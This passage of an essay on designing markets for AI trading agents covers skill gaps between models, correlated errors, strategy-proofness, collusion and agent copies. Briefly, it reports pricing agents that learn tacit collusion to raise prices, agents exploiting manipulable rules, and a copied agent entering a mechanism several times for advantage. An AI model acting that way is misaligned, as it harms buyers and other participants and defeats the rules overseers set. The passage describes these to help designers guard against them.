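|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Chance of selling an item | +6.6 points | 0.057 |

The average price was about $20, so the weaker agent cost its user roughly an eighth of the price on each deal. The loss could be a much larger share of the user's gain from trading. A buyer who would have paid up to $25 for a $20 item loses about half of her $5 gain if the price rises by $2.45. In one example, the same seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

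People with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is balanced, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Competition between AI companies might normally push users towards better agents, but not if users can't tell which are better.

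Random assignment makes it fairly clear that the choice of model caused the difference in deals. The price estimates are less certain, because they cover only items that sold and Opus may have picked better opportunities. Opus and Haiku differ in both size and training, so the experiment does not show which of these matters.

The best reply to this objection is that mechanisms need not reward skill the way haggling does. In a second-price auction, the weaker agent only has to bid what the item is worth to its user, which is the best bid however skilled its rivals are. But this protects the user only to the extent that the agent can find the truthful bid, and small models such as Llama-3-8B often could not.

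First-price auctions offer a weaker guarantee. Yaonan Jin and Pinyan Lu proved in 2023 that in equilibrium the winners' total value averages at least 1 − 1/e², or about 86 percent, of the maximum possible (cited in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, 2026). This holds for independent private values even when some bidders tend to have much higher values than others. But it assumes that every bidder bids as well as possible given the others' strategies, so it doesn't cover bidders who differ in skill. It also doesn't cover how the bidders and the seller divide the gains.

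### Many participants, one model

Economists often expect individual mistakes to cancel out in a large market. This is less likely when the agents are copies of one model. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that decision-makers who share an algorithm make correlated errors. Most of GPT-4o's errors in second-price auctions are also in the same direction, so adding more GPT-4o bidders would not cancel them out. If every bidder bids 10 percent below its value, the price is 10 percent too low whether there are three bidders or thirty.

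Suppose each model has a one-in-ten chance of misreading a new description of a second-price auction as first-price, and a model that misreads it bids two thirds of its value in every auction. If all three bidders use the same model, the seller has a one-in-ten chance of losing a third of her revenue. If they use three models that err independently, she loses that much only when all three misread the description, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance. There is a 24 percent chance that exactly one model misreads it, in which case she loses about 14 percent of her revenue. Using different models therefore makes small losses more common and large ones much rarer, without reducing the average loss.

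A designer can find shared errors by testing one model and may be able to prevent them all by changing one sentence. Human participants misunderstand rules in many ways, so no single correction would help them all. But an update to a popular model could introduce a new error for all its users at once.

### Instructions that leave something out

An agent can bid perfectly for the wrong preferences. If a user who values an item at $30 tells her agent it is worth $40, and the agent bids truthfully based on that report, she earns an average of $2.22 in the auction above instead of $3.75, a loss of 41 percent. A more capable agent would lose her just as much. If she instead understates the value by $10, she loses 26 percent.

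In Anthropic's market, the interviews lasted less than ten minutes. One employee's agent judged his taste correctly but didn't know what he owned, and bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Bargaining instructions mattered much less. Telling agents to negotiate aggressively had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on the price, once the analysis accounted for those sellers' higher asking prices.

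A true statement in the prompt can also make a model play worse. Zhu and colleagues told their four older models to be risk-averse, like someone who would pay only $4 for a coin toss worth either nothing or $10. Truthful bidding is still the dominant strategy for such a person, because no other bid can leave her with more money, whatever her rivals do. Yet the average bid fell from $2.67 below value to $4.71 below, and the error in school rankings rose from 4.2 to about 19 percent. A user who mentioned that she was cautious would therefore have got a worse bid. When told to seek risk instead, Claude 3.5 Haiku overbid by an average of $8.40.

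Some of this comes from delegation rather than the mechanism, and would also happen with a human broker. An agent could consult its user before buying. Anthropic did not allow this in the experiment, but says that agents in the real world should not trade without doing so. The mechanism still determines how much the user has to explain. In a second-price auction, she only needs to state what the item is worth to her, while in a first-price auction she or the agent also has to judge how others will bid.

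### When some participants do not optimise

An equilibrium prediction can fail badly even if most participants are rational. In the beauty contest described earlier, where the aim is to guess two thirds of the average, rational players who expect everyone to be rational guess 0. Suppose that a share q of a large group always guesses 50 and that the others know this. The best guess x then satisfies

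x = (2/3) × [50q + (1 − q)x], which gives x = 100q ÷ (1 + 2q).

If a tenth of the players guess 50, everyone else should guess 8.3, and the average is 12.5. The naive players alone would have raised the average to only 5. The rest of the increase comes from the rational players, who also guess higher because that is now their best reply.

In other markets, rational participants offset mistakes. If too many drivers go to one district, a driver who notices does better by going elsewhere, and her choice moves the market closer to the predicted equilibrium. A few capable agents may then be enough to make the theory roughly right. Before relying on an equilibrium, a designer should therefore work out whether participants gain by following others' mistakes or by doing the opposite.

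Some auctions fall into each group, and others into neither. In the private-value first-price auctions above, a bidder's best bid did not change when rivals overbid by a constant share, but in the common-value auctions it did change with rivals' mistakes. A dominant strategy avoids this problem because it is a best reply whether or not rivals are rational.

### Rules that ask little of participants

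The objections about unequal skill, missing information and irrational rivals all favour strategy-proof rules, but such rules are not always available. Albayaydh and Zhao point to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns rules that choose one of three or more options from people's rankings. If people may hold any ranking and every option can win, the only strategy-proof rule that doesn't use randomness is to let one person decide.

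Ordinary voting illustrates the difficulty. Suppose four people prefer A, three prefer B, and two prefer C, with B as their second choice. If everyone votes honestly, A wins. If C's two supporters vote for B instead, B wins five to four, an outcome they prefer to A. The theorem doesn't apply to an auction for one item because the designer knows in advance that each bidder cares only about whether she gets the item and what she pays.

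Where no strategy-proof rule exists, a designer can at least avoid making agents learn a new game each time. Feffer and Tokarski (2026), in *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms*, study when someone who understands one mechanism can work out how to play another. Their theory covers mechanisms that have different rules but pose the same strategic problem after a suitable translation. For example, suppose a first-price auction has a reserve price of $10, which is the lowest bid the seller will accept. A bidder who values the item at $30 can treat this as an auction with no reserve in which her value is $20, as long as she also subtracts $10 from her rivals' values and from all bids.

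Feffer and Tokarski show that a seller who keeps the payment rule fixed can adjust the reserve price without creating a new kind of problem for bidders. The same holds for buyers who score offers on price and quality if they use a linear formula and change only the weight on price, but not if an offer's price score depends on the lowest competing price. This matters to firms that bid in hundreds of similar auctions, such as suppliers of medicines to Chilean hospitals, and would matter equally to their agents.

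The theory assumes that participants recognise the correct translation once someone explains it. Claude Sonnet 5 could do both the first-price and second-price calculations, but it matched the "price to win" description to the wrong calculation. Designers who use a standard format should therefore call it by its standard name.

### Protection against groups

Strategy-proofness concerns one participant at a time. A stronger property, group strategy-proofness, requires that no group can misreport together to help at least one member without hurting any. The second-price auction lacks this property because losing members of a bidding ring can lower their bids or stay out, reducing the price the ring's winner pays without hurting themselves.

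A reserve price limits the damage. The table gives the seller's average revenue from three bidders with values from $0 to $49.

| Second-price auction | All bid truthfully | All three collude |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | $24.50 | close to $0 |
| Reserve of $24.50 | $26.03 | $21.44 |

With the reserve, even a ring that includes every bidder has to pay $24.50 if any member values the item at more than that. Truthful bidding remains a dominant strategy for a bidder acting alone. But one time in eight, nobody values the item at $24.50 or more, so it goes unsold. The seller also has to know roughly what bidders are willing to pay, or she may set the reserve too high.

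Checking a rule for group strategy-proofness does not reveal every kind of collusion. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) points out that pricing agents can learn to set high prices through repeated play, without communicating, and that the classical definitions do not cover this. A rule meets those definitions if no group can gain by misreporting together, but the learning agents never make an agreement. To detect this, a designer who expects the same agents to meet repeatedly has to run the market for many rounds and look at the prices.

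### Testing the wording, and not counting on confusion

GPT-5 bid correctly under the description that misled Claude Sonnet 5, so a test on one model is weak evidence about another. Designers should test the exact text that participants will receive on each model they expect, and test again when a model changes. If a model makes no mistakes in n independent trials, its true error rate is probably below 3/n, so 300 trials without a mistake suggest a rate under 1 percent. The trials should use many different values, because models often give identical answers to identical prompts. Testers need to score the bids and not just the explanations, which can stay the same when the bids improve.

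Some rules work well only while participants don't understand them. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance can be manipulated but is hard to manipulate well, and the reactive payments to taxi drivers were cheap only while drivers overlooked them. People already find such weaknesses. Wang and Fielbaum cite research on drivers who log off together to trigger higher fares, and a study that found unusual shortages of drivers at 137 locations around the world. Once one agent can work out a profitable manipulation, everyone who uses the same model may be able to use it.

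A rule can also work better when participants pursue their own interests. In Wang and Fielbaum's simulation of Manhattan, drivers' income, the platform's profit and the share of passengers served under the anticipatory policy were each 10 to 12 percent higher when informed AI drivers acted for themselves than when drivers obeyed every instruction. A designer can test for this by simulating the market with agents that know the rules in full. If the results are much worse than with uninformed agents, the rule depended on participants not understanding it.

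### Who counts as a participant

All these precautions assume that the designer knows who the participants are. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) argue that artificial agents change which institutions are possible. Familiar institutions were made for people, who cannot copy their skills and who each remain one person. A software agent's skill can be copied without its owner's account or debts, and the agent can exist for a single task.

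Their simulation shows three ways to treat a copy. It has sixteen route-planning providers, an exact copy of each provider's planner, and eight customers who post 64 paid tasks.

| Status of the copy | Who is paid | Economic participants at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A new independent supplier | The copy | 40 |
| Extra capacity that the original owner licenses | The original owner | 24, plus 64 temporary workers without accounts |
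| A successor that shares the original's duties | Whichever of the two does the task | 40, including 16 successors |

The planners complete the same tasks along the same routes in all three versions, which differ only in ownership, duties and payments. Every task succeeds, so the simulation doesn't test what happens when a copy fails to deliver. Gurney and Morstatter say the simulation has no bearing on incentives or efficiency.

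The choice can still determine whether a strategy-proof rule resists manipulation, because the usual proofs assume a fixed list of participants. Under random serial dictatorship, where students choose schools in random order, no student can gain by lying about her preferences. But if one of five students could enter five times through copies of her agent, her chance of choosing first would rise from one in five to five in nine. A second-price auction for a single item avoids this weakness, since an extra bid from the same owner can only raise the price she pays.
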